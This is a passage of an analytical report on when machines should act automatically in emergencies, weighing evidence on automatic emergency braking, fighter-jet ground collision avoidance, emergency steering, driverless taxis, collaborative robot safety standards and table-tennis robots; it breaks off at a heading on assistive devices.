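The first view's comparison of waiting with acting at once depended on *q*, the share of the machine's mistakes that a person catches in time. Takeover experiments seldom measure *q* because they usually don't let the car carry on alone. An experiment to measure it would give ordinary drivers a single unexpected emergency, with 1 to 10 s to respond. In half the trials, the car would be right and the driver could only make things worse by intervening. Researchers would report the share of people who improved the outcome and how the slowest tenth did, instead of the average takeover time.

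Running the same experiment with the same people in a simulator and on a test track would also show how much of the gap between 2.72 s and 1.14 s comes from the simulator. Both test drivers and ordinary car owners would need to take part, because training may explain the rest.

For aircraft and weapons, response time can be tested with an unannounced failure in a realistic simulator, with the usual crews and all the alarms. The Defense Science Board asked for Patriot training of this kind, including "unbriefed surprises". A manufacturer that assumes a four-second response could then publish how many crews responded that quickly. Boeing had a result from one pilot, which contradicted its four-second assumption.

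Records from the road would also help if they showed when the machine first detected the danger as well as when it asked for help. Liang and colleagues expect legal disputes over takeovers to depend on such records, and want a standard way to read them. A log that started with the takeover request would have shown an Uber operator failing to respond for 0.2 s, but not the 5.4 s before that, when the car had detected someone in the road and given no warning.

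## Does automatic action prevent more harm than it causes?

People often cannot respond in time, but letting a machine act by itself is justified only if its correct actions prevent more harm than its mistakes cause. Automatic emergency braking provides by far the most evidence, because almost all new cars in the United States have it.

### Half of rear-end crashes

The largest studies come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers pool data with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states.

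The researchers did not know how far each car had travelled, so they compared two kinds of crash. In a striking crash, the car hits the one in front, which automatic braking should prevent. In a struck crash, another car hits it from behind. Braking systems should make no difference to struck crashes, so their number shows roughly how much the cars were on the road:

$$\text{effectiveness} = 1 - \frac{\text{striking}/\text{struck, with automatic braking}}{\text{striking}/\text{struck, without it}}$$

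If cars without the system have 100 striking crashes for every 100 struck ones, and cars with it have 51, its effectiveness is 49%. The actual estimates also allowed for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the model year:

| Worst injury in the crash | Fewer crashes into the vehicle in front (95% range) | Fewer crashes into pedestrians and cyclists (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Any severity | 49.1% (48.5 to 49.7) | 8.5% (3.6 to 13.2), injury crashes only |
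| Moderate or worse | 55.3% (53.8 to 56.8) | 7.9% (2.1 to 13.3) |
| Serious or fatal | 41.8% (36.2 to 46.9) | 10.0% (1.5 to 17.8) |

Automatic emergency braking reduced rear-end crashes of any severity by 45.5% in vehicles from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 51.6% in those from 2021 to 2023. The reduction was smaller for the worst crashes, which PARTS suggests is because they often involve high speeds or impaired drivers. The records don't show whether a driver had switched the system off, so the figures measure the benefit of having it in the car, which may be smaller than the benefit of using it.

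In a 2017 study for IIHS, Jessica Cicchino found that collision warnings alone cut striking crashes by 27%, and warnings with automatic braking by 50%. If the two groups of cars were otherwise alike, automatic braking prevented about a third of the crashes that remained with warnings alone. Every car in the study with automatic braking also had a warning, so part of the 50% reduction came from drivers who heard the warning and braked. This partly supports the first view, that a person must be able to step in.

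Using struck crashes as the comparison is also a problem, because a car that brakes for no reason may get hit from behind. If automatic braking made struck crashes 10% more common, the true reduction would be 44% rather than the estimated 49%, and the estimate would leave out the harm from the extra struck crashes.

A second method, based on the actual mileage of individual vehicles, provides a check. NHTSA's *PARTS*, an overview of the partnership's work, gives a 50% reduction with this method, against 48% with the crash-based one. If both figures describe the same cars, those with automatic braking were struck in about 4% fewer crashes per mile (0.50/0.52 = 0.96). The difference is small enough to be noise, but it gives no sign of a large hidden harm.

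The carmakers have a stake in these results, and because PARTS decides by consensus, any one of them can block a decision. MITRE, a separate non-profit, holds the data and does the analysis.

### Curves, snow and darkness

PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) examined where automatic braking might work less well. It used 495,253 crashes in which the car was the striking vehicle, and compared the share of cars that had the system in different conditions. The share was unusually high on curves, on ice and snow, and among older drivers, which suggests that the system prevents fewer crashes in those conditions. It was about the same on wet roads as on dry ones.

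The result for older drivers fits earlier PARTS estimates, in which automatic braking cut crashes where the equipped car struck another vehicle by 52.3% for drivers under 25 and by 35.3% for those aged 75 or over. The result for snow is less certain, because snowy states may simply have more cars with the system.

Pedestrians are harder for automatic brakes to handle, as the 8.5% in the earlier table shows. They are small, can change direction quickly and may appear from behind a parked car. In the 2026 study, cars with pedestrian braking were over-represented in crashes with people aged 15 to 19. PARTS could not explain this, but suggests that teenagers may behave in ways that give the sensors less time.

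The study found no significant effect of darkness on pedestrian braking, but it included only 7,447 crashes and estimated that about 10,900 would be needed to detect one. An earlier IIHS analysis suggests that darkness matters. It estimated that pedestrian braking reduced serious and fatal crashes by 3% or 21%, depending on the method, though either figure could be due to chance. When crashes on unlit roads at night were excluded, the reductions rose to 30% and 33%, but these estimates were also uncertain.

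Newer cars are better at avoiding pedestrians in the dark, at least on a test track. The Brake Report's *Nighttime Pedestrian Detection Systems Improve* describes tests by the motoring organisation AAA in which cars avoided none of the night-time collisions in 2019 and 60% in 2025. High-visibility clothing helped some cars but made others fail to avoid the pedestrian at all, which is worrying for roadside workers. The 60% is much higher than the 8.5% from the PARTS crash records, partly because those records cover cars from as far back as 2015 and partly because engineers can prepare for the way a test dummy crosses.

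### Braking for nothing

Nobody has published a reliable rate of nuisance activations for cars on the road. Regulators mostly learn about them from complaints. In *NHTSA*, the truckers' magazine Land Line reports that NHTSA has been investigating Freightliner trucks since May 2023, after 18 complaints of braking with nothing in the road. Some trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane. Truckers have also described systems braking for a bridge's shadow or a guardrail on a curve.

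In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints of unexpected braking in nine months, or roughly one for every 1,200 cars. The agency knew of no crashes. The complaints involved braking while driver assistance was in use, so they are weak evidence about emergency braking by itself. The count also excludes drivers who didn't report unexpected braking.

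The harm from automatic braking depends on how often an unnecessary stop causes a crash. If one in 500 unnecessary stops gets the car hit from behind, and such a crash is as bad as the ones the brakes prevent, the system does more good than harm as long as it makes fewer than 500 unnecessary stops for each crash it prevents. Most drivers would switch it off long before it reached that rate, so annoyance probably limits unnecessary stops more tightly than injuries do. A limit on the harm itself would better protect the driver behind, who can't switch the system off.

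### The US braking rule

In May 2024 NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which requires automatic braking on new cars and light trucks and sets a higher standard than many current systems meet. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a vehicle must be able to avoid hitting one ahead of it at up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must also brake automatically for vehicles at up to 90 mph and for pedestrians at up to 45 mph. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year.

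The industry's main association asked a court to review the rule, and its president said it would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". The earlier formulas for the last moment to brake and to steer partly support this complaint. A car at 50 mph that brakes at 8 m/s² has to start braking 1.4 s before it would hit a stationary vehicle, but its driver could still swerve clear until about 0.8 s before. To meet the rule, the car must brake between those two moments, when an attentive driver may be about to steer around the vehicle.

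On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for large carmakers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announces an extension, but the 2029 date stands until the agency adopts a final rule. The agency says that 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, and it has asked the public for data on false braking. The court case has been on hold since February 2025.

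*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a campaign group, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which calls delaying the braking rule unnecessary and dangerous. NHTSA itself estimates that two years without the rule would lead to at least 720 more deaths over the years those cars stay on the road. The number would be lower if carmakers met the standard early. Larger systems of this kind could also do harm if manufacturers rushed them out with too many nuisance activations.

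### Counting saved pilots

Crash records for thousands of cars can show an average effect, but fighter jets crash too rarely for that, so the Air Force judges Auto GCAS one incident at a time. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The page is undated, but its total is evidently older than Hobbs and Li's count of 13 pilots saved by 2023. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes expanding and upgrading the system on its F-16s but gives no newer total.

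Investigators count an incident as a save only if they conclude that the aircraft would otherwise have hit the ground. Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year* describes two incidents in 2020 in which pilots lost consciousness in hard turns and the system took over, at about 2,600 ft in one case and 4,000 ft in the other. Both pilots woke during the recovery and helped to pull up, but the Air Force Safety Center still counted two saves because the pilots' actions alone would have come too late.

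A pilot who loses consciousness does not always crash. The Safety Center recorded eight such episodes in the 2020 fiscal year, across several types of aircraft. The system intervened in two, and the other six pilots came to no harm. To judge whether an intervention prevented a crash, investigators therefore need to know the flight path as well as the pilot's condition. Their evidence includes the system's own calculation that it had to act immediately, which is fairly trustworthy because the ground doesn't move and the system waits until an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

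A count of saves omits unnecessary recoveries and any crashes that the system should have prevented. The 1,670 test recoveries without a failure help fill this gap, but the test pilots knew that the system was being tested.

Before the system reached the fleet, pilots worried that it would interfere with their flying. Joseph Lyons and colleagues later surveyed 142 operational fighter pilots and reported in a 2016 paper that trust varied with pilots' general attitudes, what they had learned about the system and the situations they flew in. A single survey cannot show how much the saves changed pilots' minds. The Air Force's decision to put the system on more aircraft shows that commanders trust it, but is weaker evidence that pilots do.

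### Emergency steering: right, idle or wrong

Emergency steering is a harder test of the second view than braking, because a mistaken swerve is very dangerous. De Winter's case for letting the car steer alone rests on an experiment in *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (Bhardwaj, Lu et al., 2020).

In one experiment, 48 people aged 20 to 30 sat in a simulated car that travelled at a constant 60 km/h and could not brake. Pedestrians, deer or vehicles entered the lane from the right and stopped in the middle, leaving about one second to avoid them. A third of the participants had full automatic steering, and the others had either strong or weak steering guidance. The motor pushed about three times as hard with strong guidance as with weak guidance.

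The automation steered correctly around the first eight obstacles, then failed on the last drive. For half of each group, it did nothing when an obstacle appeared. For the other half, it swerved into oncoming traffic even though the lane ahead was clear.

| What the automation did | Full automatic steering | Strong guidance | Weak guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered correctly | 0 collisions in 128 | 6 in 128 | 29 in 128 |
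| Stayed idle | 6 in 8 | 4 in 8 | 2 in 8 |
| Swerved into traffic | 8 in 8 | 7 in 8 | 3 in 8 |

Startled drivers tended to resist a correct swerve, and they often overpowered the weak motor. When the strong motor swerved wrongly, drivers recognised the error but couldn't overpower the motor in time. Drivers with the weak motor crashed in 23% of cases when it was working and 25% when it stayed idle, so it may have been little better than no guidance. But the idle trial came last, after drivers had practised on eight obstacles, and included only eight people per group.

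De Winter and colleagues got their estimate by combining the first and third rows. With 99% correct automation, for example, strong guidance causes 990 × 6/128 + 10 × 7/8 ≈ 55 collisions in 1,000 emergencies. The same sum for less reliable automation gives:

| Share of correct swerves | Full automatic steering | Strong guidance | Weak guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 55 | 228 |
| 90% | 100 | 130 | 241 |
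| 75% | 250 | 254 | 264 |
| 70% | 300 | 295 | 271 |
| 50% | 500 | 461 | 301 |

Full automatic steering works better than strong guidance as long as the automation is right more than about 73% of the time. If the automation fails by doing nothing, that threshold rises to about 84%. Any carmaker would want reliability far above both figures before selling such a system.

The calculation treats the failures as replacing 1% of real emergencies, and this mistake matters more than the exact percentage. In the trials where the car swerved into traffic, there was no obstacle to avoid, so the failures were nuisance activations during ordinary driving. They happen in addition to real emergencies, and their number depends on how often the car swerves unnecessarily over all the distance it drives.

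If there are *N* false swerves for every 1,000 real emergencies, full automatic steering causes *N* collisions and weak guidance causes about 227 + 0.375*N*. These totals are equal at about 360 false swerves. If a driver meets one such emergency every 100,000 km, full automatic steering therefore does less harm only if it makes fewer than one false swerve every 280,000 km or so. A system that responds correctly in 99% of real emergencies can still swerve falsely more often than that, because nearly all driving happens when there is no emergency.

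The false swerves always met oncoming traffic, which makes full automatic steering look worse than it would on real roads, which are often empty. The volunteers had no brakes, which makes the guided drivers look worse, since real drivers can slow down as well as steer. Each condition had only eight people, so the 3 in 8 result for weak guidance could easily be half or twice as high in a larger sample.

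Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest a motor that pushes hard when the automation's confidence is high and gently when it is low. This would help only if confidence is low when the automation is wrong, and a car may mistake a shadow for a pedestrian with high confidence.

### Taxis with nobody at the wheel

Driverless taxis are the fullest application of the second view, because nobody on board can take over. Waymo's remote staff answer questions from the car, such as whether it can pass a blocked lane, and may suggest a route, but the car keeps control. They could do little more in an emergency. A taxi at 30 mph needs only about 11 m to stop, but it travels 36 m in the 2.72 s that drivers in experiments took on average to resume control. Remote staff would also have to wait for the video to arrive and for their command to reach the car.

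In June 2026 the US regulator NHTSA proposed letting manufacturers leave out the brake pedal in cars that have no manual controls. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that a passenger could press a pedal, by accident or on purpose, and interfere with the driving. The proposal would also require onboard systems, not signals from outside the car, to control the braking.

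Automatic action can also cause harm, as it did in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked but hit her too, and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 6 m. The designers had intended pulling over to be the safe response after a crash. A driver who had just felt the impact would probably have got out to look, but the remote staff had no time to stop the manoeuvre. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month.

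Waymo's taxis have a much better overall record. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues, who work for the company, published a comparison of the taxis' crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injury or death. The 85% figure is based on very few crashes, so its margin of error is wide.

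Critics such as Koopman object that this distance is too short to compare deaths. At the US average of about one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only 0.6 deaths. The human benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so beating it doesn't prove that a taxi is better than a sober driver in a modern car. A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly addresses the second objection. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent human-driven models with driver assistance. Waymo took part in both studies, so an outside analysis of the same data could strengthen the case.

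Even a perfect comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers would provide little evidence about the value of automatic action in the last two seconds before a possible crash. The cars also keep their distance, obey speed limits and are never distracted by phones, which may prevent more crashes than their fast reactions do.

### Do protected drivers grow careless?

A driver who expects the car to save them may follow more closely or look at the road less. In a classic study from 1980s Munich, Aschenbrenner and Biehl compared taxis with and without anti-lock brakes in one company's fleet. The taxis with anti-lock brakes crashed about as often as the others, and their drivers braked harder and took corners more sharply. The drivers seem to have used the extra safety to drive faster, as some did with the steering guidance that Melman and colleagues tested.

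Drivers may be less tempted to exploit automatic emergency braking than anti-lock brakes, which they can feel whenever they brake hard. Many may never experience an automatic emergency stop. Because ordinary owners drove the vehicles, the PARTS figures also include the effect of any carelessness the system causes when drivers are behind another car. They would not include the effect of carelessness on other kinds of crash, such as drifting off the road while looking at a phone.

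Drivers may behave differently when they know about a protection and expect it to work. Bhardwaj and colleagues told their volunteers that the automation would always help. Some volunteers with full automatic steering said afterwards that they had relied on it, and when it stayed idle they reacted late or not at all. The group with full automatic steering hit the obstacle in six cases out of eight, compared with two out of eight under weak guidance. The difference could be chance, but it is in the same direction as the result from the Munich taxis.

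### Evidence that would settle it

Carmakers could answer most of the open questions about automatic braking with data they can already collect. A car can test a more sensitive setting without applying the brakes, by recording when it would have braked. If the driver then passes safely without slowing down, braking would have been unnecessary. Regulators would get a rate of unnecessary braking per million kilometres instead of relying on complaints.

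To measure the harm, a manufacturer could send the new setting to a randomly chosen half of its cars and compare crashes of every kind, including those in which another driver hits the car from behind. Detecting a 10% rise in these rear-end crashes would take about 1,700 of them in each half. If one car in 150 is hit from behind each year, each half would need roughly 255,000 cars for a year, which is a small number for a large carmaker. The trial would also show whether drivers grow careless if researchers recorded following distances and how often people look away.

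PARTS would need data on about 50% more crashes to test the effect of lighting, so the evidence on pedestrians at night may only need more time. To judge emergency steering, engineers need to know how often the car would swerve on a clear road. They can measure that in silent mode too, before the system steers any car without the driver.

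## Do people and fast robots need to predict each other?

A robot arm moving at 1 m/s reaches a hand 30 cm away in 0.3 s, before any supervisor could press a stop button. An automatic brake on a car seldom has to act, but a robot in a workshop may have someone within reach all day, so needless stops disrupt its work more. Some engineers think such a robot only has to stop reliably before it can hurt anyone. Others think the person and robot must also anticipate each other, as two people carrying a table do.

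### Keeping a distance

The usual way to make a robot stop in time is speed and separation monitoring. A laser scanner or camera measures the gap between person and robot, and the robot slows and stops before the person could reach it while it is still moving. The gap has to cover everything that both can travel until the robot is at rest:

$$S = v_p\,(t_r + t_b) + v_r\,t_r + \tfrac{1}{2}v_r\,t_b + C$$

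Here *v*ₚ is the person's speed, *v*ᵣ is the robot's speed, *t*ᵣ is the robot's reaction time, and *t*_b is its braking time. The margin *C* covers measurement errors and how far a hand can reach in before the sensor detects it. Engineers use fixed values for the person's speed instead of measuring it. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives these as 1.6 m/s for a walking body and 2.0 m/s for a reaching arm.

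Suppose a robot reacts in 0.1 s, brakes from 1 m/s in 0.3 s (and in proportion from other speeds), and has a margin of 0.15 m. A person walks towards it:

| Robot's speed | Person's travel | Robot's travel | Margin | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.28 m | 0.03 m | 0.15 m | 0.46 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.64 m | 0.25 m | 0.15 m | 1.04 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 1.12 m | 0.80 m | 0.15 m | 2.07 m |

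The distance the person is assumed to travel is the largest part in every row. Even a very slow robot must stay almost half a metre away, so a robot that relies on distance alone can't hand someone a screwdriver.

Real cells slow the robot before stopping it. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a scanner with a warning field around a protective field. The robot runs at full speed when the warning field is clear and stops when someone enters the protective field. In between, its speed falls linearly as the person gets closer. If the fields end 1.1 m and 2.1 m from the robot, it runs at half speed when a person is 1.6 m away. The paper proposes tracking where people walk in a cell over time and redrawing the fields to match. This is a limited form of prediction that engineers can check before the robot uses it.

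The stopping rule can also include prediction. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual rule assumes a constant human speed and therefore stops robots unnecessarily. Their controller also uses the person's acceleration to forecast the smallest gap that would occur during the robot's worst-case stop. In the example above, someone who slows to a halt over the 0.4 s the robot needs to stop covers 0.32 m instead of 0.64 m, so the robot could keep going with that person 0.32 m closer. One version of the controller, which mostly adjusted the robot's speed, strayed 63% less from the planned path than a version that made larger evasive movements.

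This is run-time assurance, the pattern behind the F-16's dive recovery. Unlike the ground, though, people move, and someone who is slowing down can lunge for a dropped part. The two camps disagree most sharply about whether to let predictions shorten the safety distance. A wrong prediction there can cause a collision, whereas a wrong guess about which tool someone wants only wastes a few seconds.

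### Making contact harmless

Hand-overs need contact, so engineers limit how hard the robot can hit or squeeze during them. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 (2016) set limits for each part of the body. It allows up to 140 N on a hand trapped against a table, and twice that for an instant on a hand that is free to recoil. The same limits apply to the chest.

Engineers turn these forces into speed limits by treating the body part as a spring of stiffness *k*. All the energy of the impact goes into compressing the spring, which gives

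$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k\,\mu}}, \qquad \frac{1}{\mu} = \frac{1}{m_{\text{robot}}} + \frac{1}{m_{\text{body}}}$$

The specification models a hand as a 0.6 kg mass with a stiffness of 75 N/mm, and a chest as a 40 kg mass with a stiffness of 25 N/mm. A robot whose moving parts act like a 10 kg mass is allowed to hit a free hand at up to 1.36 m/s but a chest at only 0.63 m/s, because the heavier chest doesn't recoil out of the way. The specification also limits pressure, so a tool can make a robot unsafe even if its arm is safe. A screwdriver tip of 0.1 cm² pressing with 100 N exerts 1,000 N/cm², far above the limit for a hand.

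Many robots also detect contact without sensors in their skin. A model predicts the torque each motor needs for the current movement, and the robot compares this with the torque estimated from the motor current. If the difference passes a threshold, the robot treats it as contact and stops, goes limp or retreats. A low threshold causes false alarms whenever the model is slightly wrong, and a high one misses light contacts.

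Such a reflex does little to reduce the force of the first impact. With the values above, the force peaks about 4 milliseconds after contact for a free hand and about 28 milliseconds for a chest, while the robot needs 300 milliseconds to brake from 1 m/s. The speed limit therefore has to control the force of the impact, and the reflex deals with what follows. Retreating is often better than stopping, because a robot that stops while its gripper is pinning a hand to the table keeps the hand pinned.

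### What changed in 2025

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots, with one part for manufacturers and another for the integrators who build robots into workplaces. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares its 2011 and 2025 editions line by line. The 2025 edition absorbs most of ISO/TS 15066, previously a separate advisory document on working close to robots. It includes formulas for separation distance and methods for measuring force and pressure. Integrators must also assess each possible contact, including whether the robot could trap the person or only bump them.

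The standard also replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", because safety depends on the tool, the workpiece and the task as much as on the robot arm.

The 2025 edition does not cover consumer robots for the home, service robots that deal with the public, medical robots or equipment that lifts people. It also does not cover the driving of robots mounted on mobile platforms. A household robot that hands someone a cup therefore falls outside the most detailed rules on how hard a robot may touch a person, although its user has had less training than a factory worker.

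### Letting the robot go first

Supporters of anticipation say that stopping the robot prevents injuries but doesn't produce teamwork. In one version of their proposal, the robot predicts what the person will do. In another, the robot moves so that the person can predict it, which requires much less of the software.

Keenan and Dessing (2025), in *Movement Information from a Robotic Effector Influences Human Performance During Object Handovers*, tested who should start a hand-over. Twenty-four people in virtual-reality headsets used a hand-held grabber to take a small peg from a robot arm and put it in a holder. Each person did 96 hand-overs with each of four kinds of robot. The first started moving at once and brought the peg 35 cm forward in one second. The second waited until the person's grabber had moved 1 cm. The third matched its progress to the person's, and the fourth also mirrored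 the person's path.

People did best with the robot that went first. They started earlier than with the robot that waited, and their reaches took less time and were straighter than with either the waiting robot or the one that matched their pace. These differences were large by the usual statistical standards. So the robot with a simple movement that people could predict worked better than the one that responded most closely to them.

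In further experiments by the same team, smooth movements helped, mainly because the robot slowed down gently just before the hand-over. People also did better when the robot turned the peg to its final angle early. Roboticists call this legible motion, because an observer can tell the goal early. It differs from predictable motion, which is what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. Suppose a robot reaches for one of two bins 20 cm apart. Halfway along the straight, predictable path, its hand is only 5 cm off the midline, so an observer can identify the bin sooner if the hand swings wide to the correct side.

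The virtual arm could not hurt the volunteers, so they had no reason to hold back. A real arm that moves first might make people flinch. In an assembly study, *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025), participants felt safer with a robot they fully controlled than with one that inferred their intentions. One explained that "the robot wasn't moving on its own". People may work faster with an arm that moves first but still like it less.

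Robots that learn a person's habits can restore some of that comfort. *Multi-Cycle Spatio-Temporal Adaptation in Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) reports an experiment in which 32 people shared a painting task with four versions of a robot. After several rounds, participants rated the versions that adapted to where people moved as more fluent and less in the way, and preferred them in a final ranking. The participants were 18 to 35 years old and had practised until their performance was steady, which makes them easier to predict than new workers.

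### False starts

*Learning to Assist* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains how a robot can learn to act too early. The team trained robot arms on 100 recorded demonstrations of each task, using models that turn camera images directly into movements. The model plans 1.6 s of movement at a time and carries out half of it before planning again, so the robot is committed to its movements for 0.8 s. In the demonstrations, some of these stretches begin while the person is still tightening a bolt and end after the person has held out a hand. The model learns from them to start moving when it should wait, and the robot then offers a screwdriver to someone who isn't ready.

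Committing to shorter stretches makes these false starts rarer but can't remove them, and it makes the movements less smooth. Xu and colleagues instead correct the model's output while the robot is running, without retraining the model. Sixteen people assembled a radio with the robot, which handed over tools and parts. When the robot used the correction and committed to longer stretches, the teams worked faster and had fewer failures than with an uncorrected robot that replanned more often.

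Another of their results supports anticipation more directly. Running the better of their two models 1.5 times as fast shortened a block-placing task from 71 to 63 s, because the person had to wait for the robot to respond to each move. It did not shorten the assembly of a small chair (121 s at normal speed, 125 s at the higher speed), where the robot usually fetched the next tool while the person was busy. A robot that starts early enough has less need to be fast, and a slower robot can safely work closer to people and hits with less force in a collision.

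Robots run by learned models can also learn to move out of a person's way, but this is not a safety function. *HABIT* (2026) measured how often robots retreated when a human arm entered their workspace. One model, π0.5, yielded every time, but in a food-storage task it took 3.0 s on average to respond to a person's gesture and reach its target, and a competing model took 6.4 s. Even yielding in 30 out of 30 such conflicts would be compatible with a failure rate of one in ten. For now, a learned model can select the robot's actions while a separate monitor with a known stopping time controls whether it may keep moving.

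### Table tennis

In table tennis neither side can wait for the other. *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (Mukai, Adodin and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements showing that top players hit the ball an average of 0.66 s after their opponent does.

In *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (2024), a Google DeepMind robot played 29 people of varying skill and won 45% of its matches. It beat every beginner and 55% of intermediate players, but no advanced ones. The robot chose its stroke one time step after the opponent's hit. Choosing immediately gave too poor an estimate of the ball's speed, and waiting three steps left too little time to respond to fast balls. The robot reacted to the ball, but it also kept a simple record of which strokes worked against each opponent. When it went into a protective stop, the referee had the point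 replayed, which isn't possible in a workshop.

People quickly learned how the robot played. It always won the first game against beginners and intermediate players, but by the second game, the more skilled players had noticed that it struggled with underspin. Those who mentioned underspin in their comments were significantly more likely to win.

Sony's robot Ace has since gone much further. It uses nine cameras to locate the ball 200 times a second and a neural network that issues a new movement every 32 milliseconds (Dürr, El Gheche and colleagues, *Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot*, 2026). In April 2025 Ace won three of five matches against elite players and lost both matches against professionals. Between February and April 2026, it won at least one match against seven of eight professionals, according to Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026).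 They included Miyuu Kihara, ranked 26th in the world among women, and Miu Hirano, a former world number five. Five of the nine sessions were internal, without outside umpires. Mukai and colleagues count eight wins against nine professionals, apparently because one player came twice.

Ace did this without predicting its opponents. Its designers trained it in simulation on single shots, and say that they lacked a model of human behaviour. For the 2026 matches they rewarded it for moving early to where the ball would arrive, but this involved predicting only the path of a ball already hit. *LATTE-MV* (Etaat, Kalaria and colleagues, 2025) had suggested that robots struggled against professionals partly because they could not anticipate them. Its simulated arm returned 49.9% of fast balls without anticipation and 59.0% when a model trained on match videos forecast the opponent's next shot. Anticipating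 the person helped that slower arm, but Ace shows that fast enough sensing and movement can make up for not doing so.

Professionals found Ace hard to read. Hirano said it reaches its position early, stops, and only then hits, so she could not tell where the ball would go. Onmanorama's *Robot 'Ace' outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026) reports that Mayuka Taira, who lost to Ace in December 2025, told Sony she could not sense which shots it disliked. Ace's motion is the opposite of legible, and Sony also varies its strokes to make it less predictable. This helps Ace win points in a match but would be a fault in a robot sharing a workbench with a person.

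Even so, Ace's play had patterns that an attentive opponent could find. Rui Takenaka, an elite player, noticed that Ace returned complex-spin serves with complex spin and simple serves with simple returns, and he credited a win to this, according to tportal's *Umjetna inteligencija za stolnoteniskim stolom*, a Croatian news report. The professionals who played Ace in 2026 were all facing it for the first time, so their results are weak evidence of how it would do against someone who had practised against it for a month.

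The matches are much weaker evidence about safety than about performance. Ace's racket can move at 22 m/s, fast enough to cover 2.2 m in the 0.1 s that the robot in the earlier example needs just to react. Before each short movement, Ace's software checks that the arm could still stop without hitting itself or the table, but it doesn't check whether the arm could hit the player. Sony kept people safe by forbidding them to enter the robot's half of the court.

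### Humanoids

Walking robots with two arms make the stopping approach harder. Cutting the power brings a bolted-down arm to rest, but a humanoid may fall over. Its stopping time depends on its balance and on where it is in its stride, and it can walk towards the person. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* works through the consequences for a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the robot when someone breaks them:

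$$S = K\,T + C$$

*K* is the approach speed, *T* the total stopping time, and *C* a margin that depends on the smallest object the curtain detects. The margin is 0.13 m for a curtain that detects 30 mm objects. The curtain must then be 0.93 m from the hazard if the stopping time is 0.5 s, and 1.73 m if it is 1.0 s. If the humanoid is also walking towards the curtain at 0.8 m/s, the 1.0 s distance grows to 2.53 m. The paper restricts the robot's route and speed and uses the longest stopping time measured. It presents the result as a bound, not a certified distance, because nobody has certified the chain of parts that stops the robot.

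Humanoid robots can already keep up with people at table tennis. In *HITTER* (2025), one rallied with a human partner for 106 shots and returned smashes 0.42 s after the opponent's hit. In August 2026, another rallied with the Olympic champion Ding Ning in Beijing. Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026) reports that the humanoids in the table-tennis contest there had no onboard vision and relied on ten motion-capture cameras around the table. A kitchen has neither these cameras nor a net to keep person and robot apart.

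### What would settle the dispute

Researchers could run one assembly task with the same arm and certified monitor, and change only what the robot does within its limits. One version would wait for the person, another would predict the next tool and fetch it, and a third would make the same movements every time, along paths that make its goal clear. Each worker would use all three for several weeks. The team would count finished products, protective stops and every contact, including harmless ones.

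After the workers had got used to a version, the robot would change its usual movement once, for instance by reaching for the other bin. If workers who had learned to rely on its movements then had more contacts with the robot than those who worked with the waiting version, predictability would have a drawback that short experiments miss. Keenan and Dessing's volunteers did hundreds of hand-overs, but the arm never made an unexpected change of this kind.

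Deciding whether prediction may be used to shorten the safety distance takes far more data. To be 95% confident that harmful contacts occur in fewer than one hand-over in 10,000, a team needs about 30,000 hand-overs without any. Twenty workers who each do 300 a day would complete that many in a week. That is feasible for a factory, but a change to the software would mean starting the count again, as it would for a fleet of automated cars.

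## Assistive devices: is fast help still the person's own action?

Safety rules for workshop robots limit how hard a machine may press on a person. But an exoskeleton or an implanted defibrillator has to push, brace or shock the user's body to do its job, and the user is often frail. Nobody can approve each push or shock, because a stumble develops too quickly and a patient whose heart has stopped pumping is unconscious. This raises the question, which hardly comes up with automatic brakes, of whether a person has acted when a machine moves their own leg or finger.

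### Faster than a reflex

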